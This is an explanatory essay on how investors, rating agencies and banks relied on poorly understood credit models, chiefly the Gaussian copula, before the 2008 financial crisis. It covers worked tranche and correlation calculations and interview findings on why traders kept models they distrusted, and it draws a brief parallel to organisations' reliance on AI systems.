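# Reliance on poorly understood models before the 2008 financial crisis, and what it implies for the use of AI

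## Mortgage securities, credit ratings and the models behind them

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American home loans and spread through securities that banks had built from those loans. Investors had bought many of the securities on the basis of their credit ratings, which are grades showing how likely a debt is to go unpaid. The three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, used statistical models to help set the ratings, and banks that held the securities used other models to estimate their possible losses. Many of the people who acted on the results could not judge the models. Organisations that use AI systems often depend on them in much the same way.

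### From a home loan to a CDO

Suppose that in spring 2006 a borrower with a poor credit record, known as a subprime borrower, takes out a mortgage from New Century Financial, the second-largest subprime lender in the United States that year. In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced a pool of New Century's loans worth $881.5 million. The most common type of loan in the pool had an interest rate that was fixed for two years and then varied with market rates. The first monthly payment averaged $1,566. Even if market interest rates didn't change, that payment would rise by 18 per cent after two years, and six months later it would be about a third higher than at the start.

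Lenders kept few such loans, and by 2006 roughly three-quarters of subprime lending ended up in securities. A lender sold a batch of loans at a small profit to an arranger, often an investment bank. The arranger passed them to a trust, a legal shell that existed only to hold them. To pay for the loans, the trust issued mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the payments from a pool of home loans.

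The arranger divided these claims into layers, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. In a pool of 1,000 loans of $100,000 each, or $100 million in all, the lowest tranche might be $4 million and bear the first losses. The next $4 million might be rated BBB, near the bottom of what the agencies call investment grade. The next $12 million might be rated A and AA, and the top $80 million AAA, the highest rating. If borrowers default and the sale of their houses leaves the pool $3 million short, the holders of the lowest tranche lose $3 million and nobody else loses anything. The BBB holders start to lose money once the shortfall passes $4 million, and the AAA holders once it passes $20 million. Investors whose tranches take losses sooner receive more interest.

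The New Century pool had much the same structure, with 79 per cent of it rated AAA and losses having to pass 20.65 per cent before they reached the AAA holders. Unlike the example, it also had a surplus, because borrowers paid in more interest than the trust paid out. This surplus started at about 2 per cent of the pool a year and absorbed losses before any tranche did.

AAA tranches sold easily, but BBB tranches were harder to sell, and an arranger who could not find buyers for them often could not complete the deal. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed 77 people in these markets before and after the crisis broke. His paper *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) reports that the traditional BBB buyers asked for the electronic records of the individual loans, took as much as a week to go through them, and sometimes refused to buy until the arranger changed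 the pool.

From 1999, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) gave banks a growing alternative to these buyers. A CDO is a pool of bonds, loans or other securities that a bank has cut into tranches. The first CDOs held company debt. An ABS CDO holds tranches of other asset-backed securities, chiefly mortgage-backed ones. For example, a bank could gather the $4 million BBB tranches of 100 mortgage pools like the one above, $400 million in all, and cut the total so that the lower tranches bear the first $100 million of losses. The remaining $300 million would be rated AAA, although all the underlying claims are rated BBB. Because the BBB claims pay high interest and AAA buyers accept low interest, the bank can keep most of the difference.

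The argument for the higher rating was diversification. If ten of the hundred mortgage pools go badly enough to wipe out their BBB tranches and the other ninety hold up, the CDO loses $40 million and its AAA holders lose nothing. Everything depends on default correlation, the degree to which the securities in a pool tend to fail together. Should all hundred pools suffer alike, the figures look like this:

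| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss to BBB tranches of the mortgage securities | Loss to AAA tranches of the mortgage securities | Loss to AAA tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | none | none |
| 5% | 25% | none | none |
| 6% | 50% | none | 33% |
| 7% | 75% | none | 67% |
| 8% | 100% | none | 100% |

The real thresholds were close to these. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) calculate in *Collateral Damage* that losses of 8 per cent on the mortgages were enough to wipe out the average BBB subprime tranche, and with it the CDOs that held such tranches. In early 2007, forecasters commonly expected subprime losses of 3 to 5 per cent. Losses of only 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected level would therefore make a CDO full of BBB tranches worthless, including its AAA portion, whereas the AAA tranches of the mortgage securities themselves could withstand losses of five to eight times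 that level.

### What a rating meant, who paid for it and what it allowed

United States government bonds were rated AAA. S&P and Fitch rated the likelihood of default, while Moody's rated expected loss, the likelihood of a loss multiplied by its size. S&P wrote in 2007 that a AAA company bond and a AAA securitised issue should have the same credit quality. For mortgage securities, it required a AAA tranche to be able to withstand defaults on the scale of the Great Depression without losses.

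An investment-grade rating implies a low risk of default, which is hard to check because defaults are so rare. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that about seven in 10,000 investment-grade issuers defaulted within a year, based on Moody's figures for 1983 to 2006. If three or eleven per 10,000 default in some year, nobody can tell whether the ratings were faulty or the difference was due to luck.

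Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings. Since then, the seller of a security has paid for its rating, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Structured securities, which include mortgage tranches and CDOs, were more lucrative for the agencies than ordinary company debt. S&P charged up to 0.12 per cent of the amount issued for structured products, or $1.2 million on a $1 billion deal, compared with up to 0.0425 per cent for company debt. Moody's drew 44 per cent of its revenue from structured finance in the year before the crisis. The conflict of interest is clear, but it takes statistical evidence to tell whether it biased the ratings.

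Besides using ratings as information, many investors could not buy a security unless it had the right grade. MacKenzie reports that over 100 federal laws and 50 regulations in the United States incorporated credit ratings, and that 74 per cent of a sample of US fund managers and 78 per cent of European ones worked under a minimum-rating limit (both figures come from a 2007 study by Cantor, ap Gwilym and Thomas). Bank regulators also let banks hold much less capital against highly rated securities. In effect, a rating gave the same permission for every kind of security.

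The Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, which Ashcraft and Schuermann chose as a typical investor, had $11.2 billion to invest. It told its outside bond managers to buy nothing rated below BBB−, to keep the average rating at A or better, and to beat a general bond index. Mortgage securities without government backing made up less than 1 per cent of that index. The fund's holdings of these securities appear to have grown from $245 million to $740 million during 2006, all rated A− or higher. The managers followed their instructions and beat the index by a tenth of a percentage point after fees, or about $2.1 million.

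### Three kinds of model

Loan-level mortgage models estimate how likely each home loan is to default. The agencies built their own from the mid-1990s: Levels at S&P, Mortgage Metrics at Moody's and Resilogic at Fitch. Staff entered the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score and other details, and a formula fitted to the payment records of past loans estimated the risk. S&P's mortgage analysts used the result to scale their Depression benchmark up or down. If a AAA tranche backed by ordinary prime loans had to withstand defaults on 10 per cent of them, one backed by risky subprime loans might have to withstand defaults on 40 per cent. The models therefore determined how thick the layers beneath a AAA tranche had to be. In one of Moody's sample pools, increasing every loan by 5 per cent of the house's value raised the required cushion from 3.17 to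 4.28 per cent.

Rating a CDO required a different tool, one that estimates the possible total losses on a whole pool of debts. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek devised an early model of this type for bank loans to companies, and J. P. Morgan released a more general one, CreditMetrics, in 1997. S&P released its CDO Evaluator in November 2001, Fitch followed with Vector in July 2003 and Moody's with CDOROM in May 2004. All of these models belong to the Gaussian copula family, which ties each borrower's default to shared, normally distributed factors. The agencies' CDO analysts entered a default probability and a recovery rate for every security in the pool, along with figures for default correlation, and the output determined how much of the CDO could be rated AAA. For an ABS CDO, the analysts took the default probabilities from the ratings that the agencies had already given to the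 mortgage securities and did not go back to the home loans.

Value at risk is an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's risk department puts the one-day value at risk of its trading positions at $50 million, at 99 per cent confidence, the bank should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. The figure does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days. Banks used it internally to set limits on what their traders could hold, and under a 1996 amendment to the international capital rules it also helped determine how much capital they needed against trading losses. Supervisors can check value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, because one-in-a-hundred events occur often enough in daily data, whereas defaults on AAA debt are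 too rare for a similar check.

### Why users could not judge the models

A model is opaque, as the term is used here, when its users cannot tell how it reaches its output. Before 2008 this opacity had several largely unrelated causes, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

Complexity was one obstacle to rating an ABS CDO from the underlying mortgages up. An analyst would have had to merge the loan records of every mortgage pool beneath it, estimate the defaults, work out what each tranche of each mortgage security would still receive, and then analyze the CDO itself. MacKenzie found no case of anyone doing this with the mortgage analysts' methods, and the people he interviewed still doubted after the crisis that it was fully feasible. Many ABS CDOs contained tranches of other ABS CDOs, so the software had to work through successive layers and could run very slowly.

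The rating agencies mostly published their criteria, and Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute the problem to investors' inability to evaluate what the agencies disclosed. Some information was secret. Vasicek's model was commercially confidential, and the agencies did not reveal, for example, how far a change in local economic conditions would alter the cushion they required on a mortgage pool. But J. P. Morgan gave other banks CreditMetrics with a detailed description, because it wanted them to trade credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. S&P also supplied market participants with copies of its CDO model, CDO Evaluator, according to MacKenzie's earlier essay *End-of-the-World Trade*. A bank could thus be confident of a standard CDO's ratings before setting it up, and could design the CDO to get the ratings it wanted.

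In other cases the necessary knowledge existed elsewhere in the same organisation. All three rating agencies had one group for mortgage securities and another for CDOs, and the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given. A former insider at one agency told MacKenzie that communication between the two groups was very poor. Banks were divided in the same way. In 1997 a salesperson at Bank of America's Chicago office was showing a colleague the plan for a new CDO-like instrument. A man behind them, who called it "a really neat idea", worked in securitisation and had been doing much the same thing for years.

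It can still be reasonable to rely on a model. A pension fund cannot read 100,000 loan files, roughly the number behind the CDO in the example above, and the market would have stayed small if every buyer had needed to understand the mathematics. Overreliance means giving a model's output more weight in a decision than the evidence for its accuracy justifies. By that definition, how much trust a AAA rating deserved depended on the type of security. Subprime mortgage securities had some track record. Late payments on subprime loans doubled within six months in 2000 and stayed high for two years, and even most BBB tranches survived, although rising house prices helped by letting struggling borrowers sell their homes. ABS CDOs had hardly any track record. Only eight of the 283 CDOs that banks issued from 1997 to 1999 were of this type, and the asset-backed securities inside them had defaulted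 so rarely that the agencies had little data for estimating how likely they were to default together.

Market prices also gave investors reason to doubt the ratings. In June 2006, insurance against default cost 1.54 per cent a year on BBB subprime tranches and 0.48 per cent on BBB companies. If the two grades had meant the same thing, it is hard to see why one should have cost three times as much to insure, and Ashcraft and Schuermann remark that such gaps ought to have given investors a clue. But the buyers most likely to notice were leaving the market. Arrangers had always been able to sell AAA tranches, as one of them told MacKenzie, "to people who don't want to think". Once ABS CDOs bought the BBB tranches too, arrangers no longer had to satisfy the people who asked for the loan records.

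### The losses

In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated losses on US-originated assets at about $1.4 trillion, up from $945 billion in April. The IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2008) attributes some $600 billion of that to subprime loans and related securities. MacKenzie notes that the largest single category was ABS CDOs, at $290 billion. The IMF based its figures for securities on market prices during that month's panic, and most of the estimated losses had not yet appeared as missed payments. HousingWire reported that about $560 billion of the total had been realised by the end of September.

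The prices of ABS CDOs during the panic were, if anything, too high. Cordell and colleagues used the records of individual deals to count 727 ABS CDOs with a face value of $641 billion, and expected write-downs of $420 billion, or 65 per cent. Losses could exceed those on the underlying mortgages because a CDO could take on exposure to a tranche without owning it, by selling insurance on it through a credit default swap, and many CDOs could take on exposure to the same tranche. By their count, $64 billion of BBB subprime securities became $140 billion of the collateral in CDO pools. Many AAA tranches of the subprime mortgage securities themselves were downgraded, but only a few had defaulted when MacKenzie wrote in 2011.

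## Calculations: how a small change in one assumption altered the ratings

Suppose two bonds each have a 10 per cent chance of default, and a bank cuts the pair into two tranches so that the upper one loses money only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the upper tranche has a 1 per cent chance of a loss. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10 per cent, and the tranche is no safer than either bond. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses this example to show how much the safety of an upper tranche depends on default correlation. The Gaussian copula applies the same reasoning to pools of hundreds or thousands of loans, so anyone with the formula can calculate how wrong a rating would be if the assumed correlation were incorrect.

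### The one-factor model

Vasicek set out the simplest version in a note for his firm, KMV, *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991), and published the result eleven years later in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002). He assumed that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. The model gives each borrower a financial position, X, made of two parts:

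X = √r · Y + √(1 − r) · Z

Y is the same for every borrower and can represent the state of the economy, while Z represents the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and each borrower's Z is independent of Y and of every other borrower's Z. The square roots give X the same distribution and make the correlation between any two borrowers' values of X equal to r. If r is 0, X depends only on the borrower's own luck, and if r is 1, X is the same for every borrower.

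A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold. Let N(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and let N⁻¹ be the inverse of N. If the probability of default is p, the threshold is N⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5 per cent.

For any given state of the economy, only their own luck separates the borrowers. Their defaults are then independent, and each borrower defaults with probability N((N⁻¹(p) − √r · Y) / √(1 − r)). In a very large pool individual luck averages out, much as the share of heads settles near a half in a long run of coin tosses, so the share of loans that default equals this probability. Only Y is still uncertain. Putting in a value of Y so bad that the economy does worse only with probability 1 − q gives Vasicek's large-pool result:

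Share of loans defaulting at quantile q = N( (N⁻¹(p) + √r · N⁻¹(q)) / √(1 − r) )

At q = 99.9 per cent, this is the share of defaults that the pool should exceed only once in a thousand times.

The formula requires every loan to have the same default probability, correlation and term. Vasicek nevertheless found that it fitted the extreme losses reasonably well in a simulation of a real bank's 479 unequal loans. J. P. Morgan and the rating agencies used simulation so that each borrower could have its own default probability, but kept the normal distributions and the shared factors.

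The model can produce catastrophic losses if its user enters a high enough correlation, although critics sometimes object that a model built on bell curves rules out disasters. Its losses do not follow a bell curve even though its inputs do. In one of Vasicek's examples, with p at 1 per cent and r at 0.4, a lender that wants only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing needs capital of 11 times the standard deviation of its losses. If the losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 times would be enough.

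### How large the top tranche can be

In this example, a bank has a large pool of loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, and lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan. The bank wants a top tranche with only a 0.1 per cent chance of taking any loss, which is roughly the five-year default rate of AAA company bonds in the historical figures that Fitch used for rating CDOs.

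At r = 0.1, the formula gives (−1.645 + 0.316 × 3.090) / 0.949, or −0.704, and N(−0.704) is 24 per cent. The lower tranches therefore have to absorb defaults on 24 per cent of the loans, and the top tranche can be the other 76 per cent. The same calculation for other correlations and other states of the economy gives these shares of loans in default:

| State of the economy | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
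|---|---|---|---|
| Middling (half of all outcomes are worse) | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 outcome in 10 is worse | 9.6% | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| 1 in 100 is worse | 16.9% | 32.9% | 59.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 is worse | 24.1% | 52.3% | 88.2% |
| **Largest possible top tranche** | **76%** | **48%** | **12%** |

The average default rate is 5 per cent in every column. A higher correlation means fewer defaults in ordinary times and far more in bad ones.

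Now suppose the bank sizes the top tranche at 76 per cent of the pool, assuming a correlation of 0.1, but the correlation is really 0.3. The tranche's chance of a loss rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. On Fitch's figures, that is the risk of a company bond rated between BBB and BBB−, at the bottom of investment grade, even though the average loan is exactly as risky as the bank thought.

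Errors in the default probability have a similar effect. If p is 10 per cent instead of 5, the largest possible top tranche at r = 0.3 shrinks from 48 to about 31 per cent of the pool. A bank that assumed p = 5 per cent and r = 0.1 when the true values were 10 per cent and 0.3 would have a top tranche with about a 10 per cent chance of a loss, a hundred times what it intended. In practice, lenders recover some money by selling houses. If they always recovered half, the lower tranches could be half as thick, but the same mistakes would raise the chance of a loss by just as much.

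Small errors can change a rating because default rates differ so little between investment grades. Fitch's ten grades from AAA down to BBB− covered yearly default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 per cent.

### Repackaging the tranches

An ABS CDO repeated this process, using tranches from the first round as its assets. Coval and colleagues simulated both rounds with a simplified version of the type of model the agencies used. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, giving each bond a 5 per cent chance of default over five years and a 50 per cent recovery. Such bonds would be rated just below investment grade. They set the default correlation at 0.20 within a pool and at zero between pools.

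They cut each pool into a junior tranche for the first 6 per cent of losses, a middle tranche for the next 6 per cent and a senior tranche for the rest. The middle tranches came out at BBB− and the senior ones at AAA. Then they gathered the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO and cut it at the same points. Everything above its lowest 6 per cent qualified for AAA. The ratings changed as follows when they altered one assumption at a time:

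| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, senior | AAA | A range | AAA | A range |
| First round, middle | BBB− | BB range | B range | CCC |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Second round, middle | AAA | B range | BBB range | below the scale |

At a default probability of 10 per cent, the first-round senior tranche loses 0.01 per cent of its expected payments, and the first-round middle tranche loses 8 per cent. The second-round middle tranche, which started with the same AAA rating as the first-round senior tranche, loses half. The second-round senior tranche holds up better at 10 per cent, but at 12.5 per cent it falls straight from AAA to the B range.

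Coval and colleagues chose numbers that broadly resemble the market but don't match any particular part of it, so their simulation demonstrates the mechanism but cannot estimate actual losses. It also makes the second round look safer than it was, because it treats defaults in different pools as independent. Actual subprime pools held loans from overlapping regions and years, and all of them depended on house prices. The earlier example, in which a hundred mortgage pools each lose 8 per cent, is the opposite extreme, and the whole AAA portion of the CDO is worthless in that case.

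### Where the correlation figures came from

Vasicek had almost no data on how companies default together. According to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, he used the normal distribution because it was the most familiar way to link many variables. The first users of his approach also modelled companies, for which they had substitutes for default records. *Calibrating risk‐neutral default correlation* notes that modellers commonly took correlation from share returns or from the market prices of CDOs. Share returns could not be used for homeowners, who do not have share prices.

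*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) did not solve this problem, although journalists later made it the best-known cause of the crisis. Earlier models covered only whether borrowers default within one fixed period, and Li wanted to model when they default. He borrowed the copula function, which joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Actuaries had used it to value annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li wrote that the problem of choosing a joint distribution "has no unique solution", because many joint distributions fit the same individual risks. He showed that J. P. Morgan's CreditMetrics model already used the normal copula without calling it that, and he used the same copula in his own examples.

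One of those examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together. Readers of the paper could easily see that the contract's value depends on the correlation between defaults.

The popular account comes largely from the journalist Felix Salmon, who writes in *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) that Li worked out correlation from the prices of credit default swaps. Li's paper uses market prices to get each company's chance of default, but takes the correlation from CreditMetrics figures for company assets. The rating agencies also had little need of Li's extension. MacKenzie and Spears report that S&P adopted it only in December 2005 and that Fitch kept its one-period model. The agencies could have made the same mistake about mortgage CDOs even if Li had never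 written the paper.

Salmon is right that years of rising house prices were a poor guide. When prices are rising, struggling borrowers can sell their homes, so defaults are few and mostly reflect personal bad luck. When prices fall across the country, many borrowers lose that option at once. In the model's terms, a housing boom contains only middling or good values of Y. Recording more loans doesn't help, because even a million loans made in the same year share one value of Y.

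The one-factor formula shows how misleading such records can be. With p = 5 per cent and r = 0.6, the median outcome is defaults on about 0.5 per cent of the loans. A pool with p = 0.7 per cent and r = 0.1 has the same median. Someone who had seen only outcomes near the median could not tell the two pools apart, yet the top tranche could be 94 per cent of the second, safer pool and only 12 per cent of the first.

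Subprime records were also short because large-scale subprime lending was recent, having grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about the assumptions behind its subprime model. By the firm's account, which Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch's staff said that the model relied on house prices rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long period. If prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for a long period, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches.

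### What a careful buyer would have had to do

A buyer could have avoided guessing the correlation between tranches by working up from the home loans. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, asked 90 people in the American and British markets what such work involved. Much of it used a program called Intex, which calculated what each tranche would receive under the default rates, interest rates and other assumptions the user chose.

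For a mortgage security, one run took minutes but covered only one scenario. Interviewees said a rough price needed 100,000 runs, and decent measures of risk needed a million or more. A bank could manage that by automating the inputs and spreading the work over many computers. For an ABS CDO, a single run that started from the loans took hours, so an analyst might leave it running overnight. At three hours a run, a million runs would occupy one computer for about 340 years, or a thousand computers for about four months. None of the interviewees had tried to do this many runs for an ABS CDO. Analysts typically ran the case they expected and perhaps three bad ones.

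The CDO managers who bought BBB tranches had a week, rather than four months, to assess each one, and as the boom went on this fell to a day or less. The contents of a CDO could also change after the sale. Some investors who bought in 2005 found that their managers had since added loans from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were worse. Some CDOs even owned tranches of each other, which made the calculation circular and even a single Intex run practically impossible.

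Hardie and MacKenzie argue that the securities could not have paid for the work either. They took three actual deals and assumed that an investor borrowed $100 million to buy the highest-yielding AAA tranche of each:

| | Mortgage security | ABS CDO | CDO made of other CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after borrowing costs | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Home loans underneath | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19.6 million |
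| Income per loan | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex alone. The loan counts for the two CDOs are estimates, and the same loan could back several of the securities, so there were probably fewer different loans to study. A buyer also did not need to understand every loan. But the gap between $53 and 7 cents is so wide that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

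But yearly income is a doubtful measure of what the analysis was worth. A buyer who saw even a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole $100 million faced an expected loss of $1 million. Comparing the cost of the analysis with yearly income alone makes sense only for a buyer who already trusts the AAA rating. Investors who bet against mortgage securities found analysis worth paying for, since they expected large profits and could take their time. Even they mostly bet against the mortgage securities rather than the CDOs, perhaps because the CDOs were too hard to analyse.

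Most buyers took the agencies' shortcut and started from the ratings of the mortgage tranches, but they still needed a figure for correlation. The agencies used about 0.3, whereas a small experiment at one agency, which started partly from the loans themselves, found about 0.8. With p = 5 per cent, Vasicek's formula allows a top tranche of 48 per cent of the pool at a correlation of 0.3, but less than 1 per cent at 0.8.

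S&P's CDO program could run 100,000 scenarios on an ordinary PC in about two and a half minutes, so the difficulty of testing other figures cannot explain why anyone accepted the lower one. Coval and colleagues conclude that none of the main parties seemed to recognise how much CDOs magnified small errors. But one of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that people in the market widely understood that 0.3 was far too low, and were much less sure whether to use 0.5, 0.7 or even 0.8 instead.

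## Interviews: why traders kept using models they distrusted

The few interviews from before the losses are especially valuable, because anyone who talks about CDO models after 2007 knows how the mortgage CDOs turned out, and people who worked in the market have reasons to remember having had doubts. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with traders, brokers, regulators, rating agency staff and others. Twenty-nine were with modellers, known in finance as quants, and eight of those took place before the crisis broke out in summer 2007.

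In a second paper from the same interviews, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears examined what the modellers thought of the Gaussian copula. They had originally set out to study how correlation had become something people could trade, but five of the eight early interviewees gave an opinion of the model anyway.

### What the modellers thought before the crisis

Four of the five interviewees were critical of the Gaussian copula. One of them had developed a rival model and joked that the tape might run out before he finished listing the faults. The other three had made technical contributions to the copula, so pride would have inclined them to defend it. The fifth and most junior interviewee worked for a hedge fund and liked the model's flexibility and speed, but he said it underestimated extreme events, and he was trying a version with a different distribution.

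Five interviewees are too few to show what share of modellers had doubts, but trade magazines printed one of the same complaints in 2005 and 2006. All the tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool, so a single correlation figure should reproduce all their prices. But when traders used the model to work out the correlation implied by each tranche's price, they always got a higher figure for the top tranche than for the middle ones. Banks made the model fit by using different figures for different tranches, which contradicts the model's own assumption. One interviewee attributed the mismatch to investors' minimum return, which no correlation figure could capture. The model might put the fair return for insuring the top tranche at 0.03 per cent a year, but no investor would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.10 per cent.

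The modellers also complained that a bank could not use the Gaussian copula to work out how to protect itself. They compared it with the Black-Scholes model for options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a set price. Black-Scholes gives a method for building a portfolio of the underlying asset and safe bonds that, with continual adjustment, pays exactly what the option pays. If the option's price differs from the cost of that portfolio, traders can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. The Gaussian copula provides no such method. In January 2007 a modeller who had contributed to it told MacKenzie and Spears that people agreed on prices because they all used the same model with roughly the same inputs. Another would not call it a model, only "an elaborate interpolation", a way of filling in the gaps between known prices.

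Until about 2005, the critics had no good alternative model for CDOs. Several then appeared, including one by the modeller Martin Baxter. But MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that used Baxter's model, a fairly small participant in the CDO market.

### A common language for negotiation

Traders kept using the model partly because it helped them communicate with traders at other banks. Two CDOs with different pools and terms are hard to compare, but a trader can use the model to work back from each one's price to an implied correlation, and compare those. A hedge fund manager described another use. Two parties agree a deal at five in the afternoon, and by the next morning the prices of the underlying debts have moved. If they have agreed on an implied correlation of, say, 12 per cent, they can put the new prices into the model to get the adjusted price. This works only if both sides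 use similar models, whether or not they trust them.

The language was imprecise, however. Two banks could enter the same correlation into their own versions of the model and get 0.99 and 1.01 per cent a year, a gap large enough to spoil a deal. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to fix this by handing out a spreadsheet with Vasicek's large-pool formula for everyone to use when quoting prices. This had some success in Europe, but in the United States rival banks told clients that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model. Traders gradually stopped quoting correlations for standard contracts but still quoted them for complicated ones. Because traders could partly drop the convention within a few years, it does not explain why nearly every bank kept the model.

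### Profit on the first day

Accounting and pay explain more of why traders kept using the models. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year CDO contract for $100 million and its model values the contract at $95 million. The bank expects to earn the $5 million difference as profit over the ten years. If the accountants let the traders book it all at once, this year's profit rises by $5 million, less some reserves. Otherwise the bank records $500,000 a year. Traders' bonuses depended on the profit recorded each year, and hardly any trader expected to stay at one bank for ten years. A trader who left after four years of gradual booking would have received credit for only $2 million.

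At first, banks had wide discretion over this. One interviewee said that in the market's early years traders often sold contracts at 100 that their own bank's system valued at about 70, and that a single trade could make $20 million in profit. The energy company Enron, which had booked future profits from its contracts indiscriminately, went bankrupt in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed the next year. After that, auditors became stricter.

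Auditors now wanted the inputs to a valuation to be observable. Default correlation could not be observed, and the usual estimates from share prices were easy to challenge. Interviewees said that the auditors' demand was a major reason the big banks together set up markets in standardised CDO tranches in 2003 and 2004. Running the usual model backwards on those market prices gave a correlation figure that auditors accepted as observed, partly because everyone used the same model. A different model would have produced a different figure from the same prices.

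Auditors also wanted the future profit to be reasonably certain, so the bank had to have hedged the contract by taking other positions that would gain if it lost value. Calculating the size of a hedge requires a model, and the bank's risk controllers, who watched the traders' positions, almost always used the standard one. A trader who hedged according to a different model would look unhedged to them, and could lose the first-day profit or even permission to make the trade.

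In November 2007 one modeller described what would happen to someone who invented a much better model. The inventor's hedges would be right in the long run, but other banks would keep setting prices with the old model, so the position could lose money for years. The inventor might have left the bank long before being proved right.

A monthly service called Totem, run by the data company Markit, added to the pressure. It sent each bank's trading desk a set of hypothetical CDOs to price. A modeller who returned prices received the other banks' anonymous answers, unless the prices were so far from the average that they looked like an attempt to manipulate it. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to check their own traders. The simplest way to come out near the average was to use the same model as everyone else, with similar inputs. Comparing banks in this way could expose a desk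 that inflated its prices, but not an error that all the banks shared.

Even J.P. Morgan gave way to this pressure. Its modellers had devised base correlation, the version of the Gaussian copula that became the market standard in 2004 and 2005. According to an interviewee, the bank did not value its own contracts that way until about a year later, and switched because everyone else had. The paper's title comes from a modeller who strongly disliked the Gaussian copula and told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that its most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). He said that a bank that could not book profits on the first day would lose its traders to competitors.

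People can therefore rely too much on a model they don't believe. Traders could reasonably use the model to predict tomorrow's market price, because everyone else would use it to set that price. But the model's output also determined whether a bank could treat ten years of expected profit as already earned, and the evidence for its accuracy was much too weak to justify that. The modellers who knew this kept using the model for both purposes.

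### The 2005 correlation crisis

The standard model had failed publicly before most of these interviews. By spring 2005, a number of hedge funds held a trade offered by investment banks. The funds sold insurance on the lowest tranche of a standard pool of company debt and bought insurance on a middle tranche. They received more in premiums than they paid, and they chose the amounts so that gains on one side would cancel losses on the other if companies' creditworthiness generally rose or fell.

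Trouble at a single company, by contrast, could cause losses in one tranche but not another. In an equally weighted pool of 125 companies, one default costs the pool 0.48 per cent if lenders recover 40 per cent of the failed company's debt. A tranche that bears the first 3 per cent of losses then loses about a sixth of its value, while the middle tranche loses nothing.

On 5 May 2005 S&P cut General Motors to BB and Ford to BB+, both below investment grade. Neither had defaulted, but interviewees said that one large hedge fund then decided to close its position. That meant buying insurance on the lowest tranche, which raised its price, and selling insurance on the middle tranche, which lowered its price. Other funds with the same trade lost money on both sides, and as some of them tried to get out too, prices moved further. Several hedge funds and some banks suffered large losses. On some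 days, no correlation figure entered into the standard model could reproduce the market's prices.

People in the market disagreed about whether faith in models had caused the losses. That month a banker told Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". In January 2007 one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees disagreed, saying that no trader was stupid enough to think such a position safe against everything. The banker spoke sooner after the losses, with less time to revise the story, but was describing other people's beliefs. MacKenzie and Spears find the interviewee's account plausible because traders had built a whole business on the fact that correlations change. They acknowledge that the episode may have influenced what their earliest interviewees told them, so even the pre-crisis interviews may reflect some hindsight.

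When the model failed more persistently in 2007 and 2008, banks kept it but changed one assumption. They had assumed that lenders always recover 40 per cent of the debt after a default, and now they let the recovery rate fall when the economy was bad. Repairing the model was cheaper than replacing it because the market had shrunk and traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood the old one.

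The contracts these modellers worked on did not bring down the banks. Some banks lost about $1 billion on CDOs of company debt, which a global bank can survive, but ABS CDOs cost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. At many banks, the mortgage securities groups built and analysed the ABS CDOs, with little involvement from the sceptical modellers in the derivatives departments. One of these modellers said that the products behind the catastrophic losses were "either less quanted or not quanted at all". The Gaussian copula contributed to those losses mainly through the rating agencies.

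### Where the agencies' 0.3 came from

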